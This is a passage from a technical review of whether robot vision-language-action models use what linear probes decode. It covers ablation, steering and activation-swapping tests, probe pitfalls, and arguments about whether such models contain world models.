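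With π0.5 on LIBERO, the network scored 75% on new attempts at familiar tasks and 48% on new tasks. The gap suggests that much of its performance depends on familiarity with the task, though it still did much better than random alarms. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones.

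## Whether the robot model uses what a probe can decode

A probe's score doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with the layer it reads. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ for the height of a mug and a₂ for the distance to the shelf, and the network moves the arm by half of a₂. A probe that reads a₁ decodes the mug's height with an R-squared of 1, but the arm would move the same way if a₁ were zero.

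A robot model can easily carry information it doesn't use, because whatever the image encoder adds to a transformer's residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. To find out whether the robot's movements depend on a quantity that a probe can decode, researchers have to change the activations that encode it and check whether the movements change.

### How to edit activations, and what can go wrong

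Let a be the activations for one input and û the probe's direction (its weight vector scaled to length 1). Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the probe's output is û·a. Each of the usual tests changes the activations a and then runs the rest of the network as normal.

| Test | Edited activations | Result that suggests use |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, or ablation | a − (û·a)û | The actions change |
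| Steering | a + αû, for a chosen strength α | The actions change in the predicted way, and more for a larger α |
| Swapping, or patching | a + (û·a′ − û·a)û, with a′ from another input | The actions shift towards those for the other input |

Removing the probe's direction from the model's activations may make the robot fail only because the later layers never received such activations in training. The researcher should therefore compare the result with removing random directions along which the activations vary about as much. Setting the component along a direction to its average disrupts the network less than setting it to zero.

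Removing a quantity can also fail to show that the network uses it, if the network holds a second copy. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a case in the VLA model MolmoBot. Probes decoded the distance to the target object separately for near and far positions. Erasing 32 directions for far distances cut the R-squared there from 0.84 to nearly zero, but near distances remained decodable with an R-squared of 0.71.

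Steering with a large α can push activations well outside their normal range. Even with a moderate α, a successful push shows only that the direction can influence behaviour, and the unedited network may not rely on it. Swapping uses only values that occur in practice, but it may combine them unnaturally, such as the mug height from one scene with the image from another. Swapping all the activations instead of one direction also transfers everything else they encode about the other input.

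All of these tests can also change the wrong quantity. Suppose one activation equals h + n and another equals n, where h is a mug's height and n is the brightness of the scene. A probe that subtracts the second from the first recovers height exactly. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which raises h by 1 but also lowers n by 0.5. If the robot's movements depend on brightness but not on height, the edit will still change them.

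### Energy that a network encodes but doesn't use

*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) shows that a probe can decode information that a network does not use. The networks in the study predicted how physical systems evolve, without robots or actions. The probes decoded conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay constant as a system moves.

One network receives the angle θ and speed ω of a pendulum and predicts both a moment later. If mass, length and gravity all equal 1, the pendulum's energy is

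E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ.

A linear probe decoded the pendulum's energy with an R-squared of 1.00. Liao and Cao then took pairs of states, swapped only the component along the probe's direction, and ran the network for one step. They measured τ, the correlation over many pairs between the change in the output and the difference in energy between the two states. τ is near 1 if the output follows the swapped-in energy and near 0 if it doesn't. For the pendulum, τ was −0.01.

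Next they trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict the largest angle the pendulum reaches. With this output, the same swap gave a τ of 0.97.

The physics explains the difference. Over a short time Δt, the angle becomes about θ + ω·Δt and the speed about ω − sin θ·Δt, so a network that has θ and ω doesn't need the energy to predict them. At the turning point the speed is zero, so cos θ_max = 1 − E, and the energy of the present state is enough to determine the future turning angle.

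The pattern held in other systems, including Poseidon-B, a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters.

| System | Conserved quantity | R-squared of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for a target that depends on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
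| Wave | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The result in the last column is not very surprising, because for the pendulum and Poseidon-B the researchers kept the activations fixed and trained only a new output. If energy determines what that output must predict, and is linearly decodable from its input, the output will almost certainly learn to use the direction that encodes energy. The result is most useful as a positive control, because it shows that the swap can detect use, which makes the zeros for the next state more convincing.

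The wave example doesn't fit the claim as well. Liao and Cao mention that the network trained to predict the wave's next state encodes energy with an R-squared of only 0.13, so the information was mostly missing rather than present but unused. The 0.99 appears to come from a network trained on the energy-dependent target.

Liao and Cao found that the networks can store a conserved quantity along many directions at once, so swapping only one direction may understate how much the network uses the quantity. They call their high τ values lower bounds for this reason, but the same caution applies to the τ values of zero. When they repeated the test at several layers and with up to 16 directions, the next-state predictions still didn't depend on energy.

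They also give a rule for when a swap affects the next state. Momentum is mass times velocity, so it is a weighted sum of numbers that the network outputs anyway. Editing it changes the output automatically, with a τ of −0.71 in one set of systems, and this isn't evidence that the network relies on momentum. When Liao and Cao made the network output a nonlinear function of momentum instead, the reported value went from −1.02 to 0.60, which they interpret as real use. (A correlation can't be −1.02, so that figure must be a slope or an error.)

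In a last experiment, probes decoded the relevant quantity with an R-squared of 1.00 in all twelve networks tested. Six had learned a shortcut that worked only on data like their training data. On new kinds of data, the shortcut networks were right 14% of the time and the others 100%. The swap test distinguished the two groups, which the probes couldn't do. Liao and Cao report a correlation of 0.97 between the swap result and accuracy on new data, but with two such distinct groups, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between them.

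### Removing and steering directions in robot models

If VLA models resemble the pendulum network, they will use a physical quantity only when it helps them to predict a demonstrator's movements.

The robot's next movement is the easiest quantity to test. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* used linear probes to predict the components of π0.5's actions, with R-squared values of 0.97 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the probes' directions, the robot failed its tasks, which they take as evidence that the network relies on these directions. That is surely true for the upcoming action, but they report no comparison with random directions for this test, and failures are easy to cause. In another experiment, they replaced the activations in two layers with random vectors of the same length, and the robot failed all 50 attempts.

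The same paper reports a more informative comparison, in which selected features found by sparse autoencoders were deleted while π0.5 worked on LIBERO's object suite. Deleting a feature that best marked a concept, such as a type of object, left the success rate at 93%. Deleting one that tracked the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. So a feature can identify a concept well without being necessary for the task, perhaps because other features carry the same information.

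*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which covers steering, used linear probes to decode the gripper's position in four VLA models, with R-squared values between 0.81 and 1.00. These scores are unsurprising because some of the models receive measurements of the robot's own pose as input. The probes also recovered whether the gripper was open, but upcoming actions were harder to decode.

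The researchers then pushed the activations of two of the models along the probe directions for actions. Stronger pushes produced larger changes in the six continuous parts of the movement, such as the vertical shift, but the gripper command responded less regularly. A graded response in the predicted direction is better evidence that the model uses the information than a failure after removal, because random damage is unlikely to produce such a response.

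For whole attempts, they made the smallest edit that brings the probe's output into a chosen range. If the output ξ is below the lower limit L, the edit is

u = (L − ξ)·w / (w · w),

where w is the probe's list of weights. They add u to every token. If the probe predicts a lift of 12 cm and the limit is 20 cm, the edit raises the prediction by exactly 8 cm. Whether the robot then lifts the object higher is a separate question. In simulation, it usually did.

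They also fitted probes to choices that π0.5 would make later in the attempt, and steered those.

| Preferred behaviour | Unedited π0.5 | Reworded instruction | Steered π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

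These targets describe the robot's own future behaviour, not what happens to an object. The probe for the mug predicts where the gripper will close, but not whether coffee will spill. The paper also doesn't report steering in random directions. That comparison matters most for the banana and the bowl, because the unedited model picked each object about half the time, so steering in many different directions might have changed its choice.

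### When a successful edit has the opposite effect

Editing a feature that encodes the robot's current state can move the robot in the opposite direction from the edit, even if the network uses that feature. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* shows this by changing the wrist angle encoded in MolmoBot's activations without moving the wrist. An edit of 40 degrees made the model command a turn of about 13 degrees in the opposite direction. When the researchers repeated the edit at every decision, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle.

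The reversed movement makes sense if the model is correcting an error. A robot whose activations encode a wrist turned too far clockwise should turn it anticlockwise, so the reversal is evidence that the network uses the encoded angle. The same effect might explain an odd result from Jeong and colleagues, who shifted OpenVLA-OFT's activations along a probe direction for the mugs' current height and found that the mugs ended up slightly lower.

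To control the gripper, the MolmoBot researchers started from the output and searched for edits that reversed the open-or-close command without affecting the arm. One direction accounted for about 70% of the variation among these edits. Steering along it reversed the command but also moved the arm's joints, so even a direction derived from the output can affect more than its target. The wrist angle and the gripper command both concern the present moment.

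### Swapping activations between tasks

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports the largest swapping experiment. The researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the model at every step while it attempted another. In 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the task it was attempting. When the researchers wrote in random vectors of the same length instead, the resemblance was at chance.

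On a real arm, the swap made the robot perform the recorded task in all 26 attempts for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts. They conclude that the activations hold a movement tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLA models fail when objects move slightly.

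That conclusion seems too strong. The swap replaced the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the network has nearly finished computing the movement. The paper notes that this swap reproduces the recorded action exactly when the starting noise is also the same. The experiment is therefore close to replaying a recording, which also would not adjust to an object that had moved. It shows that the last layers contain the upcoming action, but not how the network normally determines where to reach.

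Swapping fewer activations had a different result. A linear classifier could identify which of four tasks the robot was doing from the last layer's activations, with 72% accuracy. When the researchers swapped only the 20 of 1,024 activations that contributed most to this classification, the robot still completed its original task every time for three of five task pairs. The last layer therefore encodes the task, but those 20 activations don't seem to determine which task the robot does.

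The paper's best evidence that the model uses what a probe can decode concerns the instruction. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added one direction to the activations of the filler's tokens in an early vision-language layer. This direction was the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler.

| Condition for π0.5 | Tasks completed |
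|---|---|
| Real instruction | 93% |
| Filler | 8% |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 75% |
| Filler plus a random direction | 4% |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 1% |

General damage can't explain a recovery from 8% to 75%, and the last two rows show that the choice of direction matters. However, the instruction is a feature of the present situation, and the edit only restored a goal the model could already carry out.

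### What averaging over tokens removes

Most probes of VLA models read an average over tokens, and an experiment in the same paper gives a reason to be careful with that average. The researchers passed π0.5's activations through a sparse autoencoder during a task and wrote the output back into the network. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts with an autoencoder that handled each of the 50 action tokens separately, but in only 3% with one that averaged the tokens first and wrote the same vector to all 50 positions.

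The averaging autoencoder had an R-squared above 0.95, but it learned to reconstruct the average, so this score didn't measure what averaging had removed. The paper suggests that π0.5 needs the differences between tokens to distinguish approaching an object from grasping it. The damage from averaging depends on the model. SmolVLA did equally well with both kinds of autoencoder, and X-VLA did better with the averaging one.

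For π0.5, a probe of averaged activations can score well even though the average alone can't control the robot. The steering experiments added the same edit to every token, which preserved the differences between tokens. This may be why the steered robots could still do their tasks.

### Earlier images that rarely affect the action

In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao probed Octo-Small for the previous camera image and tested whether that image affects the action. They replaced the activations of the previous image's tokens with those from another episode and measured how much the predicted action changed. Octo-Small's actions vary randomly, so they changed by about 0.15 even when the replacement activations came from the same episode. Liao and Cao subtracted this amount from the measured change.

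The swap had a significantly larger effect than usual only when the current image was completely blacked out. Blurring or partly covering the image made no significant difference. From layer 6 on, even the blackout made no significant difference, although a probe could still decode the previous image there with an R-squared above 0.30. Blocking the output tokens' access to the previous image gave the same cut-off at layer 6.

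The experiment shows that a probe can succeed at layers where editing the same tokens no longer affects the output. The information from the previous image isn't necessarily gone by layer 6, because the output tokens may already have copied it, and a later swap would not change those copies. The probe decodes past information, so the study doesn't directly test whether the model encodes predicted outcomes.

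The result also varies between models. In CronusVLA, which stores earlier images in a different form, the previous image affected the action more when the current image was clear than when it was blacked out.

### Instructions that the robot encodes but doesn't follow

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction instead of the activations. They kept a LIBERO scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Four robot models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, behaved similarly on a real robot.

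Linear probes of those two models identified the requested object almost perfectly. This is a weak test of understanding, because the probes read the tokens of the instruction, which name the object, but it does show that the network doesn't lose the name entirely. The models didn't ignore the new instruction either, since it changed their intermediate action predictions. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning had reorganised the instruction's activations around the scene rather than the object, but they don't claim to have found the cause of the failure.

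A likely cause is that each scene in LIBERO's object suite always came with the same target, so a network could learn the right movements from the image alone. In the goal suite, all tasks share a scene, so the network needs the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that with an empty instruction, π0.5 still completed 32% of tasks in the object suite but only 6% in the goal suite. As with the pendulum's energy, the network seems to depend on the information mainly when its training required it.

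### The missing test for physical outcomes

None of these robot studies edits a decoded outcome for an object, such as where a mug will come to rest or whether it will break. Jeong and colleagues come closest. Their edits to OpenVLA-OFT changed where mugs ended up, but did so by changing the robot's movement. This shows that a probe of outcomes can help to control a robot, but not that the unedited network predicts where the mug will go and picks its movement accordingly. Using a success probe to choose among π0.5's candidate actions can't show that either, because it doesn't change the activations.

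Swapping part of the network's activations between scenes could test whether the robot model uses what a probe decodes about breakage. A researcher would need pairs of scenes with the same arm pose, height and instruction, in which one mug would break if released and the other wouldn't. After fitting a breakage probe on other objects, the researcher would swap only the component of the activations along the probe's direction. If the network uses this information, replacing the sturdy mug's value with the fragile mug's should make the robot lower its hand further before letting go. The reverse swap should make it release the fragile mug from higher up.

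Repeating the swap along a direction for material would be an important control. If it had the same effect, the robot might be handling ceramic differently from plastic without predicting that anything will break. If the network was trained only on demonstrations that handle every object equally gently, it could imitate them without using fragility, so the original swap would probably change nothing, however well the probe scored.

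## Whether probe results can show that a robot model has a world model

Suppose a breakage probe scored well on new objects, and swapping its direction between scenes changed how the robot let go of a mug. These results could complete an argument that the robot model has a world model. The argument has four premises:

1. A probe can decode a future state of the scene from the activations, on held-out data.
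2. Neither the input nor the probe itself explains this success.
3. The decoded future depends on the action, including actions the robot doesn't take.
4. The robot model uses this information to choose its movements.

Molinari and colleagues' scores for OpenVLA suggest that a future state can be decoded from the model, and their comparison with input embeddings partly tests whether it could be decoded from the input alone. Jeong and colleagues provide evidence that the decoded future depends on the action, for small variations of a movement in one task. Nobody seems to have tested whether a robot model uses a decoded outcome for an object, such as whether the object breaks.

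### What each definition requires

How much of the argument is needed depends on what "world model" means. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. People use it in at least five senses when they make claims about a network's internals.

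| What "world model" means | What a researcher must show |
|---|---|
| A representation of the present state, as in the Othello studies | The present state is decodable, and neither the input nor the probe explains this |
| A prediction of what happens if the robot carries on as normal | The same for a future state |
| A transition function, which predicts the next state for any state and action | Also that the decoded future depends on the action |
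| A transition function that guides the robot's choices | All four premises |
| A description of the state that the network builds on when it learns new tasks | How the network learns, which none of the four premises covers |

By these definitions, Molinari and colleagues' scores support at most a prediction of what happens if the robot carries on as normal.

A transition function is harder to establish, because a probe that receives the candidate movement, as Jeong and colleagues' did, may compute the outcome itself. A researcher could instead give the candidate movement to the network. OpenVLA takes its earlier action tokens as input as it generates a movement, so the researcher could supply the token for "open the gripper" and probe the activations at that token. π0.5's action expert also takes a partly noisy movement as input. The probe would still have to beat a baseline that receives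 the image features and the candidate movement.

### From a failed probe to "no world model"

The opposite argument starts from an R-squared of zero or below and concludes that the robot model has no world model. It has several hidden premises:

- The low score means that the probed activations lack the information in linear form. Overfitting or a shift between training and test objects could also cause it.
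- Information that isn't there in linear form isn't there at all. The early Othello probes failed because of the choice of labels.
- Information missing from the probed layer and tokens is missing from the whole network.
- A robot model with a world model would have to encode this particular outcome.

A positive control and the other checks on a failed probe mainly address the first three premises. The last premise is a separate problem because world models can be incomplete. Someone who correctly predicts that a dropped glass will fall, but wrongly expects it not to break, still has a model of falling. If a well-controlled probe failed to decode breakage, that would support only the narrow claim that the network doesn't encode breakage. Showing that the network has no world model would take similar failures for many outcomes, including common ones such as where a pushed bowl stops.

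### The gap between the probe and the network

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the use of probes on language models and gives the standard case against reading too much into probe results. Its main objection is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so a good score doesn't show that the network uses the information.

The review describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property always had the same value, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations. A probe could likewise predict breakage from the activations of a VLA model whose demonstrations never include a breakage.

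Evidence is mixed on whether models use the properties that probes decode. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could decode well and found that the language model's performance didn't always drop much. Giulianelli and colleagues edited activations in the direction a probe suggested, and their model got better at matching verbs to subjects in test sentences. Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, but that interventions are needed to show that a model uses the property. The claim that a physical outcome is easier to extract from a robot model's activations than from the image is relative in this sense, but the claim that the model contains a world model usually isn't.

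### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict almost perfectly without seeming to learn the rules behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems had an R-squared above 0.9999 and clearly beat a baseline that repeats the last position.

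The researchers reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn to predict other Newtonian quantities. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. The team then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

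This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its path hardly depends on its own mass, so it may not be possible to work out m₁ from a list of positions. But the distance can be worked out from the positions, so this doesn't explain why it is missing from several of the formulas.

The general version of this test is the inductive bias probe, which measures how a network learns rather than what a linear formula can recover from it. The researchers fine-tune the network separately on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then compare its predictions for new inputs. If the network uses the state, its predictions should match for inputs that share a state and often differ for inputs that don't. On Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones,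 where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to play mostly legal moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board state when learning new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. When they fine-tuned models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The models seem to have kept just enough of the board to predict the next move. Imitation could likewise lead a robot model to treat sturdy and fragile mugs as the same state, if demonstrators handle them alike.

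Vafa and colleagues also point out that many descriptions of the state may be decodable from the same activations, and a standard probe can't show which one the network uses.

### When fine-tuning destroys the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that fine-tuning had damaged the physical knowledge it was supposed to measure. They compared several ways of extracting the force from the network on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

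| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Linear probe of the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers, and speed and distance became harder to decode from the neurons that changed most, while mass did not. The researchers conclude that the network dropped information that such narrow data didn't require.

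Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, all the networks were bad at predicting the next state, and a linear probe for energy failed, with a correlation of 0.21. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to calculate energy during fine-tuning.

These results seriously weaken the inference from "fine-tuning on force failed" to "the network had nothing useful about force". They are weaker evidence that the network had learned a law. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to

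x_(t+1) − 2x_t + x_(t−1),

where x_t is its position at step t. This is a weighted sum of three positions. A network that predicts the next position accurately and retains the last two therefore contains the acceleration in linear form, even if it has nothing like a law of gravity. Internò and colleagues did find a 1/r² term in a formula fitted to the probe's output, but the term could come from the orbits themselves, because real accelerations follow that law.

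The damage from fine-tuning could also affect robot models. OpenVLA's activations had a smaller advantage over its input embeddings after fine-tuning on LIBERO, possibly because the narrow data erased some of what the general model encoded. Running the same probe with the same target before and after fine-tuning would help test this.

### Why success rates can't verify physical reasoning

Good performance on robot tasks is a tempting substitute for a probe, since a robot that handles objects well presumably has some idea of how they behave. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current benchmarks can't support this inference. They divide what a robot needs into semantic information s, such as what the objects are and what the instruction asks for, and physical information p, such as mass and friction. Most VLA research, in their view, relies on the untested assumption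 that

π(a | s, p) ≈ π(a | s),

which means that knowing the physical information would hardly change the choice of action. A success could come from physical reasoning, from recognising the objects, or from a test that resembles the training data.

They also identify two deeper problems. First, even if a robot did generalise physically, researchers couldn't tell whether the ability came from robot data or from earlier training on images and text, because an object that is new to the robot data may have appeared in the web data. Second, benchmarks rarely include impossible or unsafe instructions, so researchers can't use them to check whether robot training has destroyed the original model's ability to recognise such instructions.

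Probes can help with the last problem, since a researcher can run them before and after robot training, as Xu did for fragility. But if the target correlates with the type of object, probes share the main weakness of success rates. A probe could then predict breakage from semantic information, such as whether the object is a wine glass.

Chen and colleagues go too far when they say that representations learned from images and text can't in principle encode physical properties. They are right about the hidden contents of a milk carton, but people often write about what things weigh, and photographs show broken crockery. Xu's probes decoded mass and fragility above chance. Chen and colleagues also claim in their title that VLA models "cannot" be verified to perform physical reasoning, but their argument only concerns current tests.

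They propose keeping the instruction and the type of object fixed while varying the physics so that success requires a different movement. Xu's tests with filled mugs and bowls come close to this. The same design would improve a breakage probe, because recognising a mug doesn't help predict breakage if all the test objects are mugs.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best theoretical argument that capable agents have world models, and it doesn't use probes. It proves that an agent's choices reveal how its environment works if the agent is good enough at a wide range of goals. The paper defines a world model as an approximate transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

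In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals. Suppose pushing a ball sometimes sends it into the left tray and sometimes into the right. The agent could be asked to make the ball land on the left either at least seven times or at most six times in ten pushes, with a different first action for each goal. A competent agent will take the first action for the goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating this with different cut-offs reveals roughly how likely the ball is to go left.

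If the agent can handle sequences of up to n goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.11 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For a breakage with a probability of 0.02, it is about 0.03. That is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the breakage as impossible and still satisfy the guarantee. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn about rare events. They also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not have a world model.

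The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state, that there are finitely many states, that the rules don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. Breakage violates the last assumption, since a robot can't turn a broken mug back into an intact one. A robot with only cameras also violates the first, since it doesn't see the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

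Of the argument's assumptions, current VLA models seem furthest from meeting the one about competence. The agent must pursue different goals in the same environment, but the robot models that Jiang and colleagues tested rarely went for a requested object that wasn't the usual one. If a model never achieves some of the goals, δ is 1 and the bound is infinite. In practice, the assumption may not have to hold strictly. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, researchers recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. VLA models would still have to follow a much wider range of instructions before the argument applied to them.

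Even for an agent that meets the assumptions, the theorem doesn't imply that a probe will succeed. The recovered probabilities come from the agent's responses to many different goals, and the activations for a single image and instruction don't have to contain them. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

They also warn that editing experiments risk circular reasoning. Expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an edited representation assumes that it is competent under interventions, which according to their earlier work already requires a causal world model. This concern seems limited for the swaps proposed for breakage, because the experiment can test whether the robot lowers a fragile mug further without assuming that it will.

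### World-action models as positive controls

A world-action model is a robot model that learns to predict the future as well as to act, which makes it useful for testing probes. If a probing method finds no information about the future in a network that demonstrably predicts it, then the method's failure on an ordinary VLA model is only weak evidence that the VLA model lacks that information.

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, distinguish three types of world-action model. Joint models predict future images and actions together, sequential models first imagine the future and then choose an action, and auxiliary models predict the future only during training. They compared four world-action models with three ordinary VLA models by training sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and classifying the resulting features. They called a feature predictive if it gave evidence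 about later states or actions across many episodes. The table gives the share of predictive features on LIBERO.

| Model | Type | Current-image activations | Future activations | Action activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA | 0.8% | none | 0.5% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 1.2% | none | 0.8% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 0.3% | none | 0.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | Joint | 2.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Sequential | 17.0% | 53.2% | 4.3% |
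| Fast-WAM | Auxiliary | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | Auxiliary | 13.2% | 16.9% | 59.8% |

The 53.2% for LingBot-VA suggests that the method works, because these activations are meant to represent an imagined future. It can't be fairly compared with the VLA models' results, because those models have no such activations. All seven models can be compared on the current image, where the gap is smaller but still present.

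The percentages can also mislead. They work out to about 23 predictive features out of 583 active for the current image in Fast-WAM, and about 61 out of 5,108 in π0.5, so Fast-WAM had the higher percentage but fewer predictive features. The labels are rough. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from seven statistics, one of which measures how closely a feature's direction matches later activations. That statistic could be high simply because the scene hardly changes. Mai and colleagues call the labels weak and the link to behaviour associative. The low percentages for VLA models therefore don't show that these models lack information about the future, and linear probes did find some in OpenVLA.

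A better control is to compare two networks that differ only in whether they were trained to predict the future. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, trained Fast-WAM with and without future prediction and fitted ridge probes to both, splitting the data by episode. The probes predicted the change in the encoded image between the present frame and a later one. They scored higher on the network trained with future prediction, and the gap grew with depth. Because the two networks had the same architecture and data, neither the image nor the probe can explain the gap.

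In the network trained to predict the future, the R-squared for the main direction of change in the image was already 0.69 at the first layer and rose to 0.89 at layer 20. The comparison is necessary because a reader who saw only the 0.89 might attribute all of it to future prediction.

The team then tested whether the network used this information. They erased it from the visual activations that the action part of Fast-WAM reads, and compared the resulting change in the planned movement with the change caused by new random starting noise. At layers 22 to 25, erasing information about the future changed the movement 0.41 times as much as new noise did, close to the 0.39 for erasing random directions. At layers 18 to 21, the figures were 0.44 and 0.25, so the information may have had a small effect there. A network can therefore learn to predict the future, encode the prediction in linear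 form, and still make little use of it when it acts.

Before the erasure, the researchers subtracted the part of the future that the demonstrated action and the robot's pose could predict. If a robot grips harder because a mug is about to slip, the slip and the grip are correlated, so this step removes some of the information that the robot is using. The test can still detect use, because the same kind of erasure changed the movements much more when the researchers added a small module that passes information about the future to the action part.

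The module also made future prediction more useful for the robot's performance on LIBERO-Plus.

| Version | Success without future prediction | Success with future prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| With the added module | 56.4% | 72.0% |

Future prediction helped even the original network, although the erasure had little effect on its movements. Predicting the future may have improved the visual layers in general, without the action part relying on any specific prediction.

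More matched pairs are becoming available. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds future prediction to the same VLA model in four ways and compares each with a version trained only on actions. On LIBERO-Plus, the action-only version had a success rate of 71.8%, and the other four ranged from 72.9% to 76.2%. One of the four methods discards its extra predictor after training, so the finished network has the same architecture as the action-only version and a researcher could run identical probes on both.

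Such a pair would mainly be a control for outcomes under the policy, because the network learns to predict what follows the demonstrated actions. A control for candidate actions would need a network that predicts the results of several possible actions, as some planning systems do. For breakage, both networks would also need training data that include drops.
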